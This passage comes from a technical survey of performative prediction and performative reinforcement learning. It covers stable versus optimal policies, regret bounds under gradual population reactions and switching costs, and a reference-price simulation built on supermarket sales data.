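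The state can also be very complicated, because there are infinitely many possible distributions of applicants and a bank can't learn a separate value for each. Existing methods avoid this by assuming a simple structure, such as geometric decay, so Ray and colleagues see their problem as a special case of reinforcement learning with extra structure. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) similarly assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, so that the amount of data needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

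Brown and colleagues also class performative prediction as a special case of reinforcement learning, but they asked how much a learner can achieve without all of its methods. Retraining needs no value function and no *exploration*, which means deploying a model just to learn how people respond. Retraining is enough to find a stable model, but a learner who wants the long-run optimum has to explore.

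### One constant model or a changing policy

The solution to an MDP is a policy, which can choose a different action in each state. For example, if a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 takes over when the price has been 4 for a long time and demand is 6, the planner charges the maximum price of 10 for three rounds to profit from the leftover demand. The price then falls to about 9.4, 8.2 and 7.6 over the next three rounds and continues down towards 6.55.

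Performative prediction has a narrower goal, the long-run optimum, which Ray and colleagues contrast with a policy that responds to the state. The sequence of distributions depends on where the population starts, so it is unclear what an "optimal" model would be. Brown and colleagues chose the long-run optimum as the goal because the long-run loss avoids this problem.

This makes the search much easier, because the learner chooses among models rather than among all the rules that assign a model to each distribution. But the best constant model can be much worse than the best policy.

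Suppose a company has two spam filters, A and B. At any time, each evader has adapted to one of them, and the loss is the share of evaders who have adapted to the filter in use. In each round, a share $1-\lambda$ of the evaders notice which filter is in use and adapt to it, and the rest don't change. If the company always uses the same filter, every evader eventually adapts to it, and the long-run loss is 1. The two filters are therefore equally good in terms of long-run loss, and nothing is better by that measure.

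Now suppose the company alternates between the two. Let $a$ be the loss in one round, so that a share $1-a$ of evaders have adapted to the other filter. When the company switches to that filter, its share becomes

$$\lambda(1-a)+(1-\lambda)=1-\lambda a.$$

The loss settles where $a=1-\lambda a$, which gives $a=1/(1+\lambda)$. At a persistence of 0.9 this is 0.526, little more than half the loss of either filter alone. If people react at once, the loss is 1 and alternating doesn't help. The company gains from alternating only because many evaders are still adapted to the filter it has just stopped using.

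No other sequence of filters has a lower long-run average loss. To prove this, let $y_t$ be the share adapted to A minus the share adapted to B, and let $u_t$ be $1$ when A is in use and $-1$ when B is. Then $y_t=\lambda y_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)u_t$, and the loss is $(1+u_ty_t)/2$.

1. Write the first equation as $\lambda y_{t-1}=y_t-(1-\lambda)u_t$, square both sides and average over a long time. If $Y$ is the average of $y_t^2$, the average of $u_ty_t$ is $\tfrac12\big((1+\lambda)Y+1-\lambda\big)$.
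2. Since $u_t$ is $1$ or $-1$, the same equation gives $1-\lambda\le|y_t|+\lambda|y_{t-1}|$. The average of $|y_t|$ is therefore at least $\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}$, and $Y$ is at least the square of this.
3. Putting this value of $Y$ into the first step shows that the average of $u_ty_t$ is at least $\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}$. The average loss is therefore at least $\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$.

Retraining finds this solution without any planning. Suppose everyone has adapted to A. Retraining switches to B, which has the lower loss on the latest data, and keeps it for seven rounds until more than half of the evaders have adapted to it. From then on, more than half have always adapted to the filter in use, so retraining switches in every round. It reaches the lowest possible average loss, even though it fails by the usual standard because it never settles on a model. A company that chose the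 best constant model would have a loss of 1 for ever.

The company could also choose the filter by tossing a coin in each round. If evaders adapt to whichever filter comes up, the average loss is $1-\lambda/2$, or 0.55 at a persistence of 0.9. Mandal and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* both assume that people respond to the model actually drawn, not to the mixture. If the company instead tossed a coin for every message, and evaders could adapt only to the mixture, half would adapt to each filter and the loss would be 0.5. A constant mixture would then be slightly better than alternating. How much more loss the company incurs by keeping its model constant therefore depends partly on whether a mixture counts as a constant model.

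The seller gains nothing in the long run by varying the price. Write $\theta_t=5+x_t$ and $\mu_t=5+y_t$, so that revenue is $25+5(x_t+y_t)+x_ty_t$. The transition rule becomes $y_t=\lambda y_{t-1}-(1-\lambda)x_t$. Over a long time, the averages of $x_t$ and $y_t$ are therefore opposite, so the middle term of the revenue averages to zero. Multiplying the rule by $y_t$ and averaging shows that the average of $x_ty_t$ is at most minus the average of $y_t^2$, because the average of $y_ty_{t-1}$ can't exceed the average of $y_t^2$. Average revenue is therefore at most 25, and it is lower if demand keeps moving away from 5.

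A constant model can also be preferable even when a changing one would have a lower loss. For example, a bank that switched between two credit models every month would treat identical applicants differently depending on when they applied. That is a reason to accept a higher loss, but it doesn't make the constant model optimal for the MDP.

### When the policy changes the decision process

*Performative reinforcement learning* is a different problem from the mapping at the start of this section, although the name could suggest they are the same. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) introduced it in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* for cases where deploying a policy changes the MDP itself. One of their examples is a self-driving car. Choosing a policy for responding to the surrounding traffic is already an ordinary MDP. But once such cars are common, pedestrians and other drivers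 may behave differently around them, so the same action in the same state has different consequences.

In stateful performative prediction, by contrast, deploying a model moves the population to a new state, but the transition map stays the same. Mandal and Radanović therefore classify the stateful setting as prediction and their own work as sequential decision making.

Each kind of problem has a version with an immediate reaction and one with a gradual reaction:

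| | What the learner deploys | What reacts | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless performative prediction | a model | the data distribution, at once | a bandit with models as arms |
| Stateful performative prediction | a model | the data distribution, gradually | a continuing MDP with distributions as states |
| Performative reinforcement learning | a policy | rewards and transitions, at once | a bandit with policies as arms |
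| Performative reinforcement learning with gradual shifts | a policy | rewards and transitions, gradually | a continuing MDP with whole MDPs as states |

The difference between stable and optimal solutions also exists in MDPs. A policy is stable if it is the best one for the MDP that it brings about, and optimal if no other policy would get a higher reward in the MDP that it brings about. Mandal and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy chooses $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. The stable policy always chooses $b$ and gets 0.5 per round. The optimal policy chooses $a$ a quarter of the time, which raises the reward for $b$, and gets an average of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$ per round. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ this is 0.525.

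With more states, the learner loses much of the advantage a bank has, because a policy's data cover only the states it visits, and a different policy might visit others. Mandal and colleagues must therefore also assume, when the data are limited, that the deployed policy's visits overlap enough with those of the policies being compared.

Mandal's 2026 paper shows how much this matters. In performative prediction, a learner can reach stability by mixing models, with almost no assumptions about how people respond. Mandal proves that this isn't true in performative reinforcement learning when the transitions react. The paper distinguishes two tests:

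- *Local stability* asks whether changing the choice of action would help, with each state weighted by how often the deployed policy visits it. States that it never reaches don't count.
- *Global stability* asks whether any other policy would earn more in the same environment, with each state weighted by how often that other policy would visit it.

A learner can always get as close as it likes to local stability, with a remaining gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ deployments. But Mandal constructs an example in which a mixture of policies passes the local test exactly, while every mixture fails the global test by at least a fixed amount. If the transition probabilities can vary only within a range $\varepsilon_P$, the learner can bring the global gap down to order $g\varepsilon_P/(1-g)^3$. When the learner sees only the trajectories of its own policies, no algorithm can guarantee a gap below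 order $g\varepsilon_P/(1-g)$, however much data it collects. This lower bound grows with $g$, so a learner that looks further ahead has a larger minimum gap.

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the new MDP depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. For instance, users of an online platform may take time to learn how a new version behaves. If the response is a contraction, repeatedly deploying one policy leads to a limiting MDP. This MDP corresponds to the long-run distribution, and the policy's value in it corresponds to the long-run loss. Data from one deployment again come from an environment that is still changing.

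Rank and colleagues look for a stable policy and adapt ordinary and delayed retraining to this setting. They also propose a third method, which deploys each policy several times and combines the samples from all the deployments instead of using only the last. It needs fewer samples per deployment than delayed retraining, and the saving is greatest when the environment changes slowly. If 90% of an old difference carries over to the next round, their bound allows the third method to use, at best, a little over a tenth of the samples per deployment that delayed retraining needs. In their simulations, the third method converged faster than the other two and found better policies.

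Finding an optimal policy took longer. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, presented the first method that provably finds one in polynomial time. It estimates the gradient by comparing slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces. The guarantee requires a penalty on overly predictable policies that is strong enough to outweigh the environment's reaction, and "optimal" means best with this penalty included.

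Chen and Huang also assume that the environment reacts immediately. If it reacted gradually, the gradient estimate would have the same kind of bias that leads the seller to a price of 9.09.

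## How much harder is the problem, measured in regret?

Regret, the total loss beyond that of a benchmark strategy, puts a number on the step from bandits to MDPs. The number depends on the benchmark and on the kind of losses that can occur:

| Problem | Benchmark | Growth of regret over $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | best single action | $\sqrt T$ |
| Continuing MDP with finitely many states | best policy | $\sqrt T$, with a larger constant |
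| Bandit with a charge for every switch and adversarial losses | best single action | about $T^{2/3}$ |
| Gradually reacting population that can recover from mistakes | best sequence of actions | about $\sqrt T$, with enough data per round |
| Population on which the first action has a permanent effect | best sequence of actions | $T$ |

When regret grows as $\sqrt T$, halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds. When it grows as $T^{2/3}$, halving the average takes eight times as many, and when it grows linearly in $T$, the average never falls.

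### From bandits to continuing problems

For a bandit problem with $K$ actions, $T$ rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the best possible regret guarantee is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) starts from this standard result. To see where the bound comes from, suppose one action is better than the others by $\varepsilon$. The learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials of each action to detect this difference through the noise, or about $K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. With fewer rounds it can't reliably find the best action, and its regret grows by about $\varepsilon$ per round. The hardest case is $\varepsilon = \sqrt{K/T}$, where the regret adds up to about $\sqrt{KT}$.

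Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, studied continuing MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions per state. Their benchmark is the best long-run average reward of any policy, multiplied by $T$. The difficulty depends on the *diameter* $D$, which is the smallest number such that, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most $D$ rounds on average. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{DSAT}$. Their algorithm has regret of at most order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

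With the same number of actions, the lower bound on regret is $\sqrt{DS}$ times as large as in a bandit problem. Reaching the same average regret therefore takes $DS$ times as many rounds, or 200 times as many with $S = 10$ states and a diameter of $D = 20$. The diameter matters because a learner that tries an action and lands in a bad state may need $D$ rounds to get back.

In the pricing example, even a seller who gives the goods away needs 21 rounds to raise average demand from 1 to 9 when persistence is 0.9, and 219 rounds when it is 0.99. Demand never quite reaches 10, so the diameter is infinite over the full range of demand.

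Newer bounds replace the diameter with the *span*. If two copies of a system both follow the best policy but start in different states, their long-run average rewards are the same, but one copy may collect more reward in total because of its better start. The span is the largest such difference in total reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is at most $D$, because the copy with the worse start could first move to the better state, losing at most 1 per round on the way. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithm with the best possible order of regret, $\sqrt{\text{span}\cdot SAT}$. The algorithm doesn't need the span as an input.

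A seller who starts with a demand of 10 can earn 450 more in total than one who starts with a demand of 0. This difference is the span. The highest possible revenue in one round is 90, so the span is only 5 when revenue per round is scaled to between 0 and 1, even though the diameter is infinite. At a persistence of 0.99, the span is 50. It is proportional to $1/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the persistence, and is one way to measure how much harder a slow reaction makes the problem.

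Neither bound applies directly to the seller, because demand can take infinitely many values, which would make $S$ infinite. The lower bound also describes the hardest MDP of a given size, while the seller's demand follows a simple rule with very few unknown numbers.

### Problems that restart

Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, came to almost the opposite conclusion for episodic MDPs. They compared episodes of $H$ rounds with a *contextual bandit problem*, in which the learner sees a randomly drawn state, chooses one action and receives one reward. After $N$ episodes, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

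$$\sqrt{SAN} + S^2A,$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can guarantee less than order $\sqrt{SAN}$ even in the contextual bandit problem. The extra term $S^2A$ stops mattering once $N$ is larger than $S^3A$, which is 10,000 episodes with 10 states and 10 actions. From then on the two problems are about equally hard. The length of an episode affects the regret only through logarithms, whereas Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that the regret must grow as $\sqrt H$.

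The result depends on an assumption that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, however long the episode is. Zhang and colleagues chose this scale to make the comparison with bandits fair. If every *round* could bring a reward of up to 1, an episode could bring up to $H$, and the main term would be $H$ times as large. Since $N$ episodes take $T = NH$ rounds, it would be

$$H\sqrt{SAN} = \sqrt{HSAT}.$$

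This is the bound for continuing MDPs with the episode length in place of the diameter. Longer episodes therefore only slightly increase the number of episodes needed, but each episode takes longer.

Unlike a bank, the learner also starts over after every episode, so a bad decision can spoil at most one. Zhang and colleagues do not cover continuing problems, although they suggest that their techniques may apply to some of them.

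### Paying for every switch

Having to wait after every change of model is similar to incurring an extra loss for the change. In a bandit problem with *switching costs*, the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its action. Dekel and colleagues proved that the best possible regret is then of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. They point out that this problem is a simple MDP, with the previous action as the state. Here, adding a state changes the exponent of $T$, not just the constant.

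The argument is easier to follow in an earlier version by Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*. An adversary fixes the losses of two actions, A and B, in advance:

1. The loss of A follows a random walk, so it goes up or down by a random amount of size about 1 in each round.
2. The loss of B follows the same walk, but is always higher by $T^{-1/3}$ or always lower by $T^{-1/3}$. The learner doesn't know which.
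3. A learner who stays with one action sees only the random walk and learns nothing about the difference. A switch reveals a little, because the change in loss then includes the difference as well as the random step.
4. Detecting a difference of $T^{-1/3}$ through noise of size 1 takes about $T^{2/3}$ switches, and these cost $T^{2/3}$. A learner who switches much less often can't tell which action is better. It loses about $T^{-1/3}$ per round, which also adds up to $T^{2/3}$.

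A random walk can drift very far, so this version needs losses without fixed limits. Dekel and colleagues solved this with a walk that takes steps on many time scales. The value in each round is one random step away from the value in an earlier round, whose number is found by changing the last 1 in the current round's binary number to a 0. Round 180 builds on round 176, for example. This walk very probably stays within fixed limits, and each switch still reveals little.

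*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) shows that the exact order of regret for large $T$ is $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ divided by $\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)$. Gan also proves that the usual method, which keeps one action for a whole block of rounds, is slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within a block and gives the most weight to losses just before and just after a switch, when the random walk has moved least. A learner whose population reacts gradually needs nearly the opposite weighting, because the data are most biased just after a switch.

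These lower bounds require an adversary who arranges the losses to hide the difference between actions. If each action's losses are instead independent draws from a fixed distribution, the learner can test each action in one long stretch, with only $K-1$ switches. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of actions, the learner can then keep its regret to at most order $\sqrt{T\log\log\log T}$, which is practically $\sqrt T$, with about $\log\log T$ switches.

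In stateful performative prediction, the only new randomness comes from sampling, so there is no adversary and the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound doesn't apply. The bound might become relevant if an outside influence, like the one in Lee and Zrnic's model, moved demand up and down the way the adversary's random walk does.

### Regret when past actions matter

Ordinary regret compares the learner's action in each round with another action it could have taken after the same history. This comparison makes little sense when taking the other action in earlier rounds would have changed that history. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) therefore introduced *policy regret*, which compares the learner's total loss with the total loss of taking the other action from the start.

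The seller who uses the zeroth-order method without waiting settles at a price of 9.09. No other price would earn more in the next round, so the ordinary regret is zero, but the policy regret against a constant price of 5 grows by 16.7 each round. Arora and colleagues warn that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by "learning how to make its competitors look bad", and this seller has done so by driving away most of the customers.

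Their remedy is a form of waiting. Suppose that losses depend only on the current action and the last $m$ actions. The learner keeps each action for a block of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ greater than $m$, and passes the average loss of the block to an ordinary bandit algorithm. If that algorithm has a regret of $R(J)$ after $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

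Each of the $T/\tau$ blocks starts with up to $m$ misleading rounds, which contribute the term $Tm/\tau$. The algorithm makes one decision per block and keeps it for $\tau$ rounds, which gives the term $\tau R(T/\tau)$. If $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt J$, this second term is of order $\sqrt{T\tau}$, and blocks of about $T^{1/3}$ rounds give a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

Under geometric decay, the population's memory has no such limit, but only a share $\lambda^k$ of it is left in the $k$-th round of a block. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the leftover effect over a whole block is at most $\lambda+\lambda^2+\cdots = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. The proof by Arora and colleagues still works if this bound replaces $m$. The bound is 9 at a persistence of $\lambda = 0.9$ and 99 at $\lambda = 0.99$.

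Against an adversary, the best possible regret can be of order $T^{2/3}$ even if the learner sees the loss of every action. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved this for losses that may drift and that depend on the current action and the two before it. So a bank that can score every model on its current applicants would still face a $T^{2/3}$ lower bound if its losses were adversarial.

### What changes with a fixed transition map

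Without an adversary, the seller can do better. Suppose there are $K$ possible prices, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the seller wants to do as well as the best constant price. A simple method is to eliminate bad prices in stages:

1. Post each remaining price for $n$ rounds and average the measured losses.
2. Drop every price whose average is clearly worse than the best one.
3. Make $n$ four times as large and repeat.

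The leftover effect of the previous price adds at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ to the total over a block of any length $n$. It therefore biases the block's average by at most $\lambda/((1-\lambda)n)$, while the error from noise shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. In long blocks the noise is much larger than this bias, so the seller can compare prices about as well as in a bandit problem.

There are at most $K$ blocks in each stage, and the number of stages grows only as $\log T$. Up to logarithmic factors, the total regret is then of order

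$$\sqrt{KT} + \frac{\lambda K}{1-\lambda}.$$

A gradual reaction adds the second term but leaves the first unchanged. With ten prices and a million rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 3,200. If the first blocks last four rounds, the seller needs at most 90 blocks, so the leftover effects add up to at most 810 at a persistence of 0.9. At 0.99 they could reach about 8,900 and become the larger part of the regret. (These figures leave out constant factors in the first term.)

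This argument assumes geometric decay and a short list of prices. With a continuous range of models, the learner needs further structure, such as smoothness or convexity, as it does when people react immediately.

### One population that can't be reset

The elimination method's regret is measured only against the best constant price. *Online Performative Decision Making with Latent Distribution States* (Chen and Hanasusanto, 2026) uses a stricter benchmark, a planner who knows all the rules, sees the state exactly and chooses the best action in every round. For the seller, the two benchmarks differ by a bounded amount, because varying the price gains nothing in the long run. In other problems, the difference grows with the number of rounds. At a persistence of 0.9, if the company with two spam filters never switched, it would have no regret against the best constant filter but would lose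 0.47 more per round than the planner.

Chen and Hanasusanto assume that the population affects rewards and the next state only through a few averages, such as average demand. Both are linear functions of known features, with coefficients that the learner has to estimate while making decisions.

Their main condition is *recoverability*. Take any two states $x$ and $y$ and any action in $x$. There must be a matching action in $y$ such that:

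- the two rewards differ by at most $C$ times the distance between $x$ and $y$, and
- the two next states are at most $\alpha$ times as far apart as $x$ and $y$, for some fixed $\alpha<1$.

Suppose two populations start a distance $s$ apart, and one follows the best plan while the other uses the matching actions. Their rewards differ by at most $Cs$ in the first round, $C\alpha s$ in the second, $C\alpha^2s$ in the third, and so on, for a total of at most $Cs/(1-\alpha)$. A small error in predicting the next state can therefore reduce future reward by only a small amount.

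The seller meets this condition by charging the same price in both populations, with $\alpha=0.9$ and $C=9$. One unit of demand is then worth at most 90 in future revenue, twice its value at a constant price of 5.

With high probability, the regret is at most of order

$$\underbrace{\sqrt T}_{\text{learning the rules}} + \underbrace{\log T}_{\text{revising the plan}} + \underbrace{\frac{T}{\sqrt n}}_{\text{estimating the state}} + \underbrace{T\Delta}_{\text{rounding}},$$

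leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the number of people sampled for each estimate and $\Delta$ is the spacing of the grid on which the learner does its planning. The constants depend on the number of features and on $1/(1-\alpha)$ instead of on the number of states, so infinitely many demand levels are not a problem.

With a fixed sample size, however, the term $T/\sqrt n$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the average regret may not go to zero. To guarantee that it does, $n$ must grow faster than $(\log T)^2$ and the grid must get finer. It isn't clear that a single population requires ever larger samples. Chen and Hanasusanto prove a lower bound of order $T/\sqrt n$ only for a series of unrelated populations, and they note that a learner that follows one population can also use earlier observations of that population.

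The algorithm is *optimistic*, meaning it plans with the most favourable rewards and transitions that are still consistent with the data. This leads it to try actions whose effects are still uncertain. But with little data, it may also plan for an attractive future state that no action can bring about, so it discards predictions that would violate recoverability.

In a simulation with 105 runs at each of ten lengths, from 400 to 12,800 rounds, this version had lower median regret than both unrestricted optimism and a method without optimism. Chen and Hanasusanto designed the simulation to mislead unrestricted optimism by including a transition feature that had no real effect. The result therefore shows that the safeguard can work, but not how often a learner would need it.

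### When the first action is irreversible

Chen and Hanasusanto also prove that some condition like recoverability is necessary. They construct two worlds, labelled $\sigma=1$ and $\sigma=-1$, in which the first action determines everything that follows:

1. The learner chooses a first action $a$ between $-1$ and $1$. It has no information about which world it is in.
2. The population moves to the state $u=\sigma a$ and stays there for ever, whatever the learner does next.
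3. In every later round, the reward is $(1+u)/2$.

A planner who knows the world chooses $a=\sigma$ and earns 1 in each of the remaining $T-1$ rounds. The learner earns $(1+\sigma a)/2$, so it falls short by $(1-\sigma a)/2$ per round. Averaged over the two worlds, this shortfall is $\tfrac12$ for every choice of $a$. In at least one of the worlds, the expected regret is therefore at least

$$\frac{T-1}{2}.$$

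Chen and Hanasusanto write $H$ for the number of rounds, so in their notation the bound is $(H-1)/2$. After one round the learner can work out which world it is in, but can no longer use this knowledge. Arora and colleagues similarly prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret below order $T$ against every adversary with unlimited memory. Their adversary penalises the learner in every later round for its first action alone.

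Contraction rules out both constructions. In each, two populations in states $u$ and $v$ stay $|u-v|$ apart forever, even if they face the same actions from then on, but a contraction would bring them closer in every round. The seller's first price can change average demand by at most 1 in the first round, and by round 50 at most 0.006 of that change is left. A bad first price therefore has a limited total cost, and the seller can use what it learned from that price.

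Recoverability is a weaker requirement than contraction. A population that doesn't forget on its own can still be recoverable if the learner's actions can steer it back. But customers who close their accounts may never return, whatever the bank does later. If many people behave like this, the guarantees based on contraction no longer apply, and trying out a model could do permanent damage.

### Planning ahead for reference prices

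To estimate how much planning ahead is worth, Chen and Hanasusanto built a pricing simulation from the sales records of Dominick's, a supermarket chain. Customers compare the current price with a *reference price*, which they have formed from past prices. Demand is higher when the current price is below the reference price. If $p_t$ is the price in week $t$ and $r_t$ is the reference price, then

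$$r_{t+1}=\lambda r_t+(1-\lambda)p_t.$$

This has the same form as the seller's demand equation. A discount attracts customers now but lowers the reference price and therefore later demand.

They fitted the demand model to weeks 1 to 239 of the data, used weeks 240 to 299 for validation, and tested pricing methods over the 100 weeks from 300 to 399. The test covered 39 products, with one store for each, and 20 random seeds for the noise in demand. A *myopic* method maximised the estimated profit of the current week, while the others planned for all the remaining weeks. The average profits per product over the test period were:

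| Method | Profit | Share of full-information profit |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 3,286 | 83% |
| Myopic, with optimism | 3,355 | 85% |
| Planning ahead | 3,641 | 92% |
| Planning ahead, with optimism | 3,703 | 93% |
| Planning ahead with full information | 3,969 | 100% |

Without optimism, planning ahead earned 10.8% more than myopic pricing and did better for 36 of the 39 products. The average gain was 355 (95% confidence interval 246 to 464). Optimism added another 1.7% for the methods that planned ahead, so most of the improvement came from taking future reference prices into account.

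Chen and Hanasusanto selected cases in which reference prices mattered, so the gain of 10.8% is not an estimate for supermarkets in general. Of the 369 products they started with, 211 had enough data, and 39 of those also met conditions such as an adequate fit in the validation period and a positive effect of the reference price. For each of the 39, they compared several pricing methods on the validation weeks and picked a store where the effect mattered for pricing. They did not use the test weeks to make any selections, so the comparison is fair for these products and stores, but the average gain across all of Dominick's products could be much smaller.

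The experiment is also semi-synthetic. The model was fitted to real prices and sales, but the customers in the test were simulated and followed exactly the kind of demand model that the learner assumed. The learner was also given the reference price, which a real shop would have to infer. With real customers, a wrong model of demand could reduce or even reverse the benefit of planning ahead.

The size of the gain probably also depends on the permitted price range, because the planner with full information chose one of the two limits in 91% of weeks. The range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past prices. Chen and Hanasusanto didn't test the best constant price, so the 10.8% may include profit that a seller could have earned without changing the price from week to week.
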